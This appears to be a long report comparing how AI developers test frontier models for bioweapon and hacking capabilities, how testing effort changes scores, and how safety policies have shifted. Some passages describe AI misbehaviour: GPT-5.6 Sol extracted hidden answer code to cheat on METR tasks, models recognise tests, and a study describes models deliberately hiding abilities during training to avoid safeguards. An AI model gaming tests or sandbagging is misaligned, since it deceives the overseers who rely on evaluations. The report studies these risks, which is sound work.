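| ExploitBench | 41 known bugs in V8 | 5 attempts per bug in each of two modes; 300 turns | Earlier models | None | 222 full exploits in 410 runs |
| OSS-Fuzz | About 830 entry points in open-source software | Not stated | Earlier models | None | Top score on 17 |
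| Firefox 147 | 50 categories of crash | 5 attempts each | Earlier models | None | 245 full exploits in 250 trials |
| ExploitGym | 869 known bugs | 2 or 6 hours | Earlier models | None | More exploits than Mythos 5 |

The long-form virology, question and DNA tests concern known weapons. Mythos 5.1 passed two of them but scored far below the mark on the DNA test, which Anthropic plans to drop. That test's automatic grader can reject designs that might work and accept some that wouldn't, so Anthropic no longer considers the score a meaningful guide to whether a design is biologically viable.

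From all this Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" the threshold for known weapons. It applies the safeguards anyway, as it did with earlier models. The company writes that once the safeguards are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed the threshold. That makes sense, because a more exact answer wouldn't change what it does. As a result, the scores on these tests now have little influence on that determination.

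### One determination, step by step

The determination still matters for novel weapons. The steps of the RNA design test are listed below, along with whether Anthropic's policy fixed each one or left it open.

1. Threshold (fixed). A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

2. Skill (open). Anthropic chose to test the design of biological sequences, on the grounds that many routes to a new weapon depend on it.

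3. Task (open). It used a challenge from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model gets a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment it knows nothing else about. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score as high as possible. The data are unpublished, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

4. Baseline (open). Dyno has given the challenge to 57 people since 2018, drawn from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The policy's own baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, plays no part in the scoring.

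5. Version (open). Anthropic tested the final model. For its red teaming (attempts by testers to get dangerous help out of the model) and for its automated tests on known weapons, it relied largely on an earlier snapshot without the training that makes the model refuse.

6. Effort (open). The model got eight attempts, with the limits in the table and a graphics processor. The people had instructions to spend no more than two to three hours.

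7. Pass marks (open). Anthropic set one mark at the 75th percentile of the human scores and another at the best human score, and compared both with the model's mean over its attempts.

8. Result. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark on both prediction and design. On prediction it also beat the 90th percentile.

9. Weighing (open). Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient" as an early indicator. It put more weight on what human experts reported after working with the model.

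10. Decision (fixed in who makes it). The policy gives the determination to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's conclusion was that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold.

The policy allowed Anthropic to count either the mean or the best of the model's eight attempts, and its choice of the mean in step 7 affected the result. One attempt beat the best human on prediction, so the model would have passed the higher mark there as well if Anthropic had counted the best attempt. There is a good argument for the mean, because a real weapons designer couldn't tell which of eight designs was best without testing them in a laboratory.

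Mythos 5.1 also passed the mark on the other automated test for novel weapons, which involves predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble. The determination was still negative, which is consistent with how Anthropic uses these marks. Passing one indicates only a "notable capability." A model could be excellent at designing sequences and still be unable to run a weapons program.

Most of the evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold came from people. The biology experts gave it a median score of 2 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. They and other testers found that it rarely produced new ideas, went along with weak questions, presented guesses as if they were figures, and made plans that ignored limits on space and staff. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. Since the threshold is about replacing world-leading specialists, a 4 is the closest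 thing to a pass mark in this part of the assessment, but Anthropic doesn't state how many experts would have to give it.

Some of the human evidence pointed the other way. In a tabletop exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against a fictional engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists, and three were general microbiologists. The pathologists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The best microbiologist's team beat one of the pathologists' teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, agree that the microbiologists largely made up for their lack of specialist expertise.

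That is roughly the kind of substitution the threshold describes, although an ordinary plant pathologist has less expertise than a world-leading specialist. Every team had the model, so the exercise also can't show how much of the catching up was due to the model. A more cautious company could have put this result at the center of its argument.

Testers generally found the disqualifying weaknesses in the earlier snapshot, where Anthropic suspects they are somewhat stronger than in the released model. Anthropic writes that similar weaknesses are easy to see in the released model too, but that the problem modestly lowers its confidence. Testers used the snapshot because it would refuse less and so reveal more of the danger, but that choice may have made the model look like a less capable scientist.

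### Biology at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI groups its tests by the threshold they relate to. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has one section on tests for the High level in biology, another on tests for the Critical level, and a third on tests that are only informational. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity.

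OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists eight biology tests. Four deal with laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and knowledge relevant to weapons. The other four deal with how particular proteins, viruses and other biological systems behave. One has the same name as Anthropic's virus shell test.

Tests with the same name can produce results that aren't comparable. Anthropic ran its virus shell test under five conditions, which differed in whether the AI model had a public protein model to help it and which data it could use to train its own protein model. Mythos 5.1 had the best score of any model tested in two conditions and scored slightly below Opus 5 in two others. The order of these two models changed with the condition, so a comparison with an OpenAI model would need to test both companies' models under the same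 condition.

OpenAI also uses tests whose answers nobody could have looked up. In Bio-Probe, which Turner quotes from the GPT-6.2 card, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Using unpublished results guards well against leaked answers, but 21 experiments is a small sample. If a model got 14 right, a 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from roughly 45 to 83 percent. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe as exploratory, which suits a test of that size.

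SecureBio, an outside organization that specializes in biological risk, also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of the model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found the model highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

SecureBio's most important finding was about safeguards. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early variant of the model rarely refused to help on a test about evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A tester with only the updated variant would have recorded no help on that test, even though the model's underlying abilities were the same. A capability score therefore means little unless the company also states which safeguards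 were active.

Google DeepMind publishes some of its results in separate documents, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). If the proportions Epoch AI counted still hold, the company relies more on automatically graded questions than its two competitors do. Its results would then be the easiest of the three to repeat and compare, but the least similar to what happens when a person attempts laboratory work with a model's help.

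### Three hacking tests, three impressions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company's hacking tiers come from a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known kinds of attack but needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model carries out whole operations alone, develops new offensive capabilities, and adapts to keep its access to a system.

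Anthropic ran all four hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. It also offers the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with filters that block dangerous requests and usually pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this makes Fable 5.1 perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, so a test of the public version would have measured the older model's ability.

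With the safeguards off, how capable Mythos 5.1 appears still depends on the test. It wrote a full working exploit in 98 percent of trials on Firefox 147 and 54 percent of runs on ExploitBench, but earned the top score on about 2 percent of the entry points in OSS-Fuzz. If the pass mark were 50 percent, it would pass the first two tests and fall far short on the third.

The tests differ in how much of the work the testers have already done. In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found, and the browser's outer layer of protection is missing. In ExploitBench, it gets a vulnerable version of V8, with several protections switched on, and the patch that fixes the bug. In OSS-Fuzz, it has to find a flaw in fully updated software by itself and then exploit it as far as it can. Not every flaw can lead to full control of a program, so even a perfect hacker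 might score far below 100 percent on this test.

The most impressive result therefore comes from the test that gives the model the most help. Tier 2 requires both new capabilities and staying power, but three of the four tests begin with a known bug, and none includes a defender who responds to the attack. Even a score of 100 percent on all four would not show whether a model had reached Tier 2.

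Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 because it had "yet to see novel offensive capability". Anthropic added that the model was getting closer to Tier 2 and that the scores had led the company to strengthen its safeguards. It did not set a Tier 2 pass mark for any of the tests, and its description of the tiers does not define "novel". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported equal or better results on every hacking test and again no sign of novel offensive capabilities.

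OpenAI's Critical level focuses on discovering and exploiting flaws. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without anyone directing it from one stage to the next. Anthropic's Tier 2 also covers the rest of an operation, including what happens after the break-in. A model that was excellent at finding flaws but poor at operating inside a network could therefore be Critical at OpenAI and Tier 1 at Anthropic, without either company making a mistake.

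A company's conclusion alone shows only roughly how capable a model is. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google DeepMind's document, the model reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. Google DeepMind's framework gives no number for either, so the model might be just past the alert threshold or almost at the critical level. A reader would need the tests and scores to tell which, and the pass marks to check the company's judgment.

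Some of this variety comes from the subject itself, because skill in finding security flaws helps people repair them as well as exploit them. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to weigh these benefits to defenders when they manage the risk. Two companies could therefore agree about what a model can do and still disagree about how alarming it is. The Forum also reports an emerging consensus among its members on the main cyber thresholds and how to test for them, though the September determinations suggest that this consensus is still incomplete.

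### Can readers compare ExploitBench scores?

ExploitBench and ExploitGym are the best candidates for a direct comparison, because both companies ran them on models released in the same week. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym.

Mythos 5.1's result on ExploitBench can be reported as several different percentages. The benchmark divides the work of building an exploit into 16 steps and awards a flag for each. Anthropic ran the model in a plain mode, with one uninterrupted attempt, and in a mode where the software told it to keep trying if it stopped early.

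- In the plain mode it captured 11.80 of the 16 flags on average, or 74 percent.
- With the reminders to continue, it captured 12.61, or 79 percent.
- Across both modes, it built a complete exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54 percent.

A company could also count a bug as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. If every attempt at every bug had the same 54 percent chance of success, five attempts would solve a bug about 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.46⁵). The figure for Mythos 5.1 is probably lower, because some bugs are harder than others and a model tends to fail on the same ones repeatedly. Still, the model could score 54 percent or above 90 percent, depending on how the company defines a solved bug.

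Astra's 100 percent would be very impressive if it is an average over all flags and all runs, but it might represent a much smaller lead over Mythos 5.1 if it counts bugs solved at least once. The percentage alone doesn't show which measure it is. Anthropic obtained its own scores with safeguards off and with the benchmark authors' software, and it cautions that they may not be comparable with public results from models with their normal safeguards on.

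ExploitGym has similar problems. Testers can run it with the usual software protections on or off, and Anthropic reports results for two-hour and six-hour limits. An exploit counts only if it uses the intended bug, and the model being tested also judges whether it did. A lenient judge would raise the score, and another company's model might judge differently.

OpenAI's figure of 42.4 percent doesn't match any whole number of successes on the full benchmark of 869 tasks. Success on 368 tasks would round to 42.3 percent, and success on 369 to 42.5. Most likely, OpenAI averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks, and either would be another difference in method.

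Astra was very strong on ExploitBench, and Mythos 5.1 was strong too, but the figures don't show how far apart they were. For that, the companies would have to report the same measure, with the same number of attempts, time limit and protections. This would take little extra work, since they already run the tests. In the Astra card's section on harmful requests, OpenAI similarly warns that scores from its own earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because graders, data and other details change.

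### Do the results support the conclusions?

Critics of these assessments often agree with the determination but object to the reasoning. For example, the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't reach the threshold for novel weapons. But it objects that the determination relies too heavily on the opinions of a small group, possibly fewer than ten experts, and that no third party checked it.

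The review also questions how much effort went into the RNA test. It estimates that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, comparing wages of $150 to $250 an hour with a price of $50 for a million tokens. On those figures alone, two to three hours of human work would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as a million tokens, though the cost of the model's graphics processor narrows the gap a little. With a larger budget, the model might have scored higher.

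Anthropic also tried a more generous version of the test, with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Anthropic changed several conditions at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra time and tokens, but it suggests that the standard version understates what the model can do with more help.

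Another complaint is that readers can't tell what would have changed the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Anthropic's November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but he wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". In a new tabletop exercise, graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The passages he quotes don't indicate whether 30 days, or a feasibility score of 6, would have been enough.

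Anthropic often assesses a new model by comparing it with an earlier one, which strengthens this complaint. For example, it found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses. Even if each comparison is sound, a series of modest improvements can carry a model across a threshold without any single step looking decisive. A fixed standard would reveal this, but a comparison with the previous model might not. Mowshowitz doubts that the current method will detect when someone works out how to get around the models' weaknesses.

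Epoch AI adds that, for most tests other than automatically graded questions, companies publish too little for readers to tell what a given performance means. The 5.1 card does better in places because it includes the experts' full rating scales. Readers can see what a score of 2 means, but not the work that received it. Companies have reason to withhold some of that work, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could itself be dangerous. Inadequate reporting is a problem outside biology too. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

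Anthropic concedes a good part of the criticism in its own cards. It holds the determination on novel weapons "with some uncertainty", and acknowledges that automated tests alone can't settle the matter and that getting the most out of a model is difficult even for experienced researchers. In response, it restricts access to some advanced biology help for Mythos 5.1 anyway, beyond what it does for weaker models such as Opus 5. These restrictions limit the damage if the determination is wrong, but they don't make it easier to check whether the determination is right.

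SecureBio helped build Anthropic's virology tests, Dyno graded the RNA designs, and Frontier Design Group ran the tabletop exercise. Anthropic also writes that external testers contribute to its decisions on the main risks. But the card reports no independent judgment of whether the biology results justify a conclusion, which is a different task from helping to build or grade a test. OpenAI gave SecureBio 18 days between first access and final report, and published an assessment that SecureBio's staff can publicly dispute.

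## How much does the effort put into a test change the result?

In hacking tests, a bigger computing budget can change a model's result as much as a year of AI progress does. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task with a limit of 50 million. The higher limit raised the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. AISI had earlier found that time horizons measured with the lower limit doubled every 4.7 months, and at that pace a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months.

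Effort doesn't always matter this much. On some programming and medical tests, a larger budget makes almost no difference, and experiments with better software around the model have had mixed results.

### Larger token budgets

Several experiments support the hacking result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular each gave models much higher limits than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when allowed more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

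AISI saw a similar pattern on two simulated networks, where seven models had to chain together as many as 32 attack steps. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million brought gains of up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get these gains.

Long tasks need more tokens, which explains much of this. AISI compared 78 of its own hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, looking at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, however good the model is. One of the simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

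A low token cap also understates progress from one model to the next, because newer models make better use of a large budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

These figures may somewhat exaggerate the effect. AISI estimated the low-budget horizons from longer runs, counting a task as failed if the model solved it only after passing the lower limit. A model told at the start that it had 2.5 million tokens might have used them differently.

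*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers more than hacking. It reports tests of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same scaffold. Each model worked on each task ten times and could submit many answers per run, but it was told whether each answer was right in only five of the ten runs. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget went from the top of its usual range to the experiment's limit. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget so that the gains can be compared.

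| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual limit, tokens | Raised limit, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
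| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

For each tenfold increase in the limit, TerminalBench scores rise almost as much as FrontierMath scores. Raising the limit seems to add little on TerminalBench only because the usual limit is already close to the raised one. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, since it comes from 12 tasks and the gains differed a lot between models.

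A larger token budget doesn't necessarily help a model that keeps running out of tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Much larger simulated budgets barely improved its success rate, probably because it was using the tokens without making progress. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that the effect of budget differed between attack and defense. When finished runs were rescored as if spending limits had been lower, success on Cybench rose with the budget. On a test of defensive security work, the runs that cost more didn't reliably do better.

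### Scaffolds, prompts and further training

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant tasks, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The other two made the model plan first, and one also had it review its progress. On the harder tasks, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 points for GPT-5.5.

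A software fault spoiled some of the Opus runs. The gap for Opus is 28 points if those runs are excluded and 14 points if they count as failures. The simple loop also used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. Still, Starace had predicted before the experiment that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold, and the results went against this. Starace also cites earlier work by Pimpale and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that the same Claude model scored 33 percent on a set of programming tasks with light elicitation and 62.2 percent with heavy elicitation.

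METR got a different result on its own software tasks. In February, METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It resampled the results many times and counted how often each setup did better. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat it in only 14.5 percent. METR also raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary estimate barely changed.

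These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. A METR researcher's note on the method's limits (METR, 2026) gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's usual horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it isn't directly comparable with AISI's figures. Comparisons on the same tasks have somewhat smaller errors, but a scaffold that made the model 20 percent better could still easily go unnoticed.

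The effect of prompts is harder to isolate because each scaffold has its own prompts. Claude Code and Codex use much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, so METR's result at least suggests that longer instructions don't automatically help.

Further training made a large difference to a small open model's results in *Cyber-Zero* (2025). Researchers trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic records of agents working through hacking challenges, and its success rate in one attempt on a standard set of challenges rose from 2.0 to 7.7 percent. Training of this kind may teach a model new skills as well as bring out those it already has. Whether the skills are new hardly matters if the threat is someone who steals the weights, since they could train the model too, but it does matter if attackers can only reach the model through a chat window.

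### One attempt or ten?

Suppose a model has an 8 percent chance of solving a task in one attempt. In ten independent attempts, it has about a 57 percent chance of solving the task at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁰). If the pass mark is 50 percent, the model fails when given eight attempts (49 percent) and passes when given nine (53 percent).

This calculation works for a single task if the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success. It overestimates the average score on a set of tasks, such as the bugs in ExploitBench. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had varying success on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance on each task in that last group, its average score for one attempt would also be 50 percent.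 Ten attempts would raise the share of tasks it solved at least once to about 67 percent, but applying the calculation to the 50 percent average would give 99.9 percent.

The trained Qwen model's score of 7.7 percent is close to the 8 percent in the example. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it and its attempts independent, two attempts would have raised its score to 14.8 percent. Its actual score with two attempts was 9.6 percent.

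The number of attempts can still change the result a lot. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the effect of splitting a fixed number of tokens among ten runs instead of using them all in one long run. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath, the average rose by only 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than one long one.

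How testers should score repeated attempts depends on whether an attacker could fail and try again. Someone looking for a way into a piece of software can often run it on their own computer, try a thousand times without anyone noticing, and see at once when an exploit works. In that case, testers should count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. But an intruder inside a company's network may set off an alarm with the first mistake, so the success rate for a single attempt is more relevant.

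Many attempts are also less useful to people who can't recognize the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9 when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain relied on lenient scoring, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores on most benchmarks fell. A novice who asks for a laboratory protocol and gets ten versions may have no safe way to find the one that works.

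Reliability matters when a model has to act for a long time without help. A model that completes each stage of an operation 80 percent of the time gets through ten stages in a row only 11 percent of the time, unless it can recover from its mistakes. According to METR's note on limitations, some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds more than 98 percent of the time. Reliability this high is difficult to measure. For a 99 percent time horizon, testers would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, and almost none of the tasks could be faulty.

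### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

A model that solves a task fairly can do that task, but if it fails, the tester learns only that it didn't succeed with those tools, that budget and that number of tries. Ten failures in a row on a single task are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. A hundred failures would lower that limit to about 3 percent, but only for the setup the tester used.

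AISI gives a hypothetical case in which a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. A developer that ran only the 2-million-token test could honestly report a low score for a model that was over a threshold. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues more generally that a capability claim reported without its elicitation setup is a claim about a testing configuration rather than about the model itself.

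High scores can mislead too, if the model didn't earn them fairly. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the time horizon is about 11 hours.
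- If METR leaves the cheating runs out, it is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, basing this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a seemingly small change to a prompt might change the estimate considerably. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

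### Models that recognize tests or hold back

More effort from testers helps only if the model is also trying. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which means testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily underperform on it, but a model would need to recognize tests to hide an ability only during them.

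Repeated attempts are useful when a model fails because a task is hard for it, since the next attempt may go better. They would be much less informative if the model were deliberately underperforming, because it could recognize the test and fail on every attempt. Raising the token limit has the same weakness, since the model can use the extra tokens without trying to solve the task.

Further training is a stronger method because it can reward the model for successes it reaches by trial and error, making them more likely. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes how this could fail. A model that recognizes that it is being trained this way might avoid ever taking the successful actions, leaving nothing to reinforce. The researchers studied this in a simulated biosecurity test, where such a model would have a reason to hide what it knows to avoid extra safeguards.

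Testers who treated a new model's failure on tasks its predecessor solved as suspicious would get many false alarms. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test, and most of these drops probably have ordinary causes.

### When should testers stop?

One approach, which OpenAI's framework takes, is to put as much effort into a test as a realistic attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers partly on this. It gave one developer 50 percent on this item because the developer listed elicitation methods without showing that they matched what attackers would do.

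This rule can already exclude some common limits. An average run with AISI's 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Almost any attacker can afford that, so a developer could hardly justify a limit of 2.5 million tokens by saying that attackers can't afford more. The rule gives much less guidance about attackers with money and skill, such as governments, who can build their own scaffolds and run thousands of attempts. It also needs regular updating as token prices fall.

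Testers could instead continue until the gains level off. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when the last doubling of the token budget raises the score by less than about 0.3 points, which is equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a tester following the rule would have had to continue past that point.

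Scores can also level off with one kind of added effort when another kind would still raise them a lot. On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing, but ten separate runs raised the share of good answers from 50 to 78 percent with the same total number of tokens. A developer that tried only longer runs would have stopped testing much too early. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would require testers to check whether a larger budget still lets a model complete harder tasks.

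AISI has also released a tool called optstop, which ends a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money, but a stable score doesn't show whether more effort would change the result, since a model that refuses every request gives a very stable score of zero.

Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that would fail anyway. A tester with limited money could sensibly stop at the budget where it is lowest. A criminal who wants many cheap break-ins would probably spend about the same, but an attacker who needs only one success against an important target would spend much more.

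A third approach is to leave a margin for later improvement, as Anthropic tried to do in 2023 by setting its thresholds well below the danger point. The experiments on hacking suggest that a developer worried about models with a horizon of 8 hours, but testing with only 2.5 million tokens, might need a sevenfold margin. That would put the threshold at a little over 1 hour, which would also catch many models that are nowhere near dangerous.

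For hacking, it therefore makes more sense to test with a budget that a serious attacker could afford and keep the margin for what the test can't cover, such as better scaffolds or further training. The margin would also need regular revision, because newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones did, and a margin based on last year's models may be too small for this year's.

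## Have the rules and the tests changed over time, and in which direction?

Since 2023, frontier safety frameworks have become much less exact about testing, but the companies have often made cautious decisions under them. Anthropic's first policy set a testing schedule, a safety margin, sample tasks and a pass mark, and the current version has none of these. But Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened safeguards several times because they could not rule out that a model was dangerous. The most worrying change is to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which the company reworded in May 2026. A model it described the next month may have met the old wording.

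### What counts as drift?

A new test causes drift only if the same model would have got a different result on the old one. The most reliable way to check is to run both versions on the same models and publish both sets of scores. Anthropic did this when it updated the software for its virology test. The scores of two models moved by three or four points but stayed above twice the pass mark, so both models passed both versions.

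Companies often have good reasons to replace a test. It may be saturated, meaning models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Its answers may have leaked into the training data, or its grader may be faulty. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned for leaks by telling testers to replace any memorized task with a new one of similar difficulty.

OpenAI did something similar with Astra. After the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model had already seen some of the answers. It therefore built an internal version of the test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that were made public more recently. On this version, Astra ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI published the old score and its reason for distrusting it, and both tests supported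 the stricter rating, so there is little cause to suspect drift here.

A change is harder to judge when a company decides that its old test was too cautious, because the new test is meant to raise fewer alarms. A company can also keep its tests and reword the threshold. This can change a determination just as drift can, but outsiders are more likely to notice it because the thresholds are public.

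### The numbers in Anthropic's first policy

The most detailed test in the 2023 policy measured whether a model could copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take an expert two to eight hours. One was to write a simple program that would spread to poorly protected computers, and another was to add a feature to Flask, a common tool for building websites. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the pass mark by passing at least half the tasks. Each try had a budget of about $1,000, roughly the cost of an expert's working day. A person had to read the transcripts to check that failures were genuine.

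Because one success in ten tries was enough to pass a task, this pass mark was much stricter on the company than "50 percent" sounds. If all five tasks were equally hard and the tries were independent, a model that succeeded on only 7 percent of its tries would have about an even chance of passing each task (1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52), and so about an even chance of passing at least three of the five. The whole test would have cost $50,000 at the maximum budget.

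The table shows what became of the main testing rules.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 to February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | After a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements | No separate schedule for tests; a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety margin | Sixfold, in effective compute | Informal forecasts of later improvement | None in the main text |
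| Elicitation | Best known techniques, for up to 1 percent of training cost | What a realistic attacker could do, with some basic further training as a minimum | None in the main text |
| Named tasks | Five samples for self-copying | None, but software tasks of two to eight hours served as a checkpoint | None |
| Pass mark | Half the tasks, with one success in ten tries | None | None |
| Doubt about a threshold | After an alarm, pause if safeguards aren't ready, and investigate | Treat the model as over the threshold | No general rule for the company |
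| Tests for the next level up | Define them before training models at the current level | Dropped in March 2025 | None |

Anthropic removed most of the numbers from its policy in October 2024, well before the 2026 rewrite. In the policy's change log, it explains that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The science of evaluation was also too immature to support a precise safety margin.

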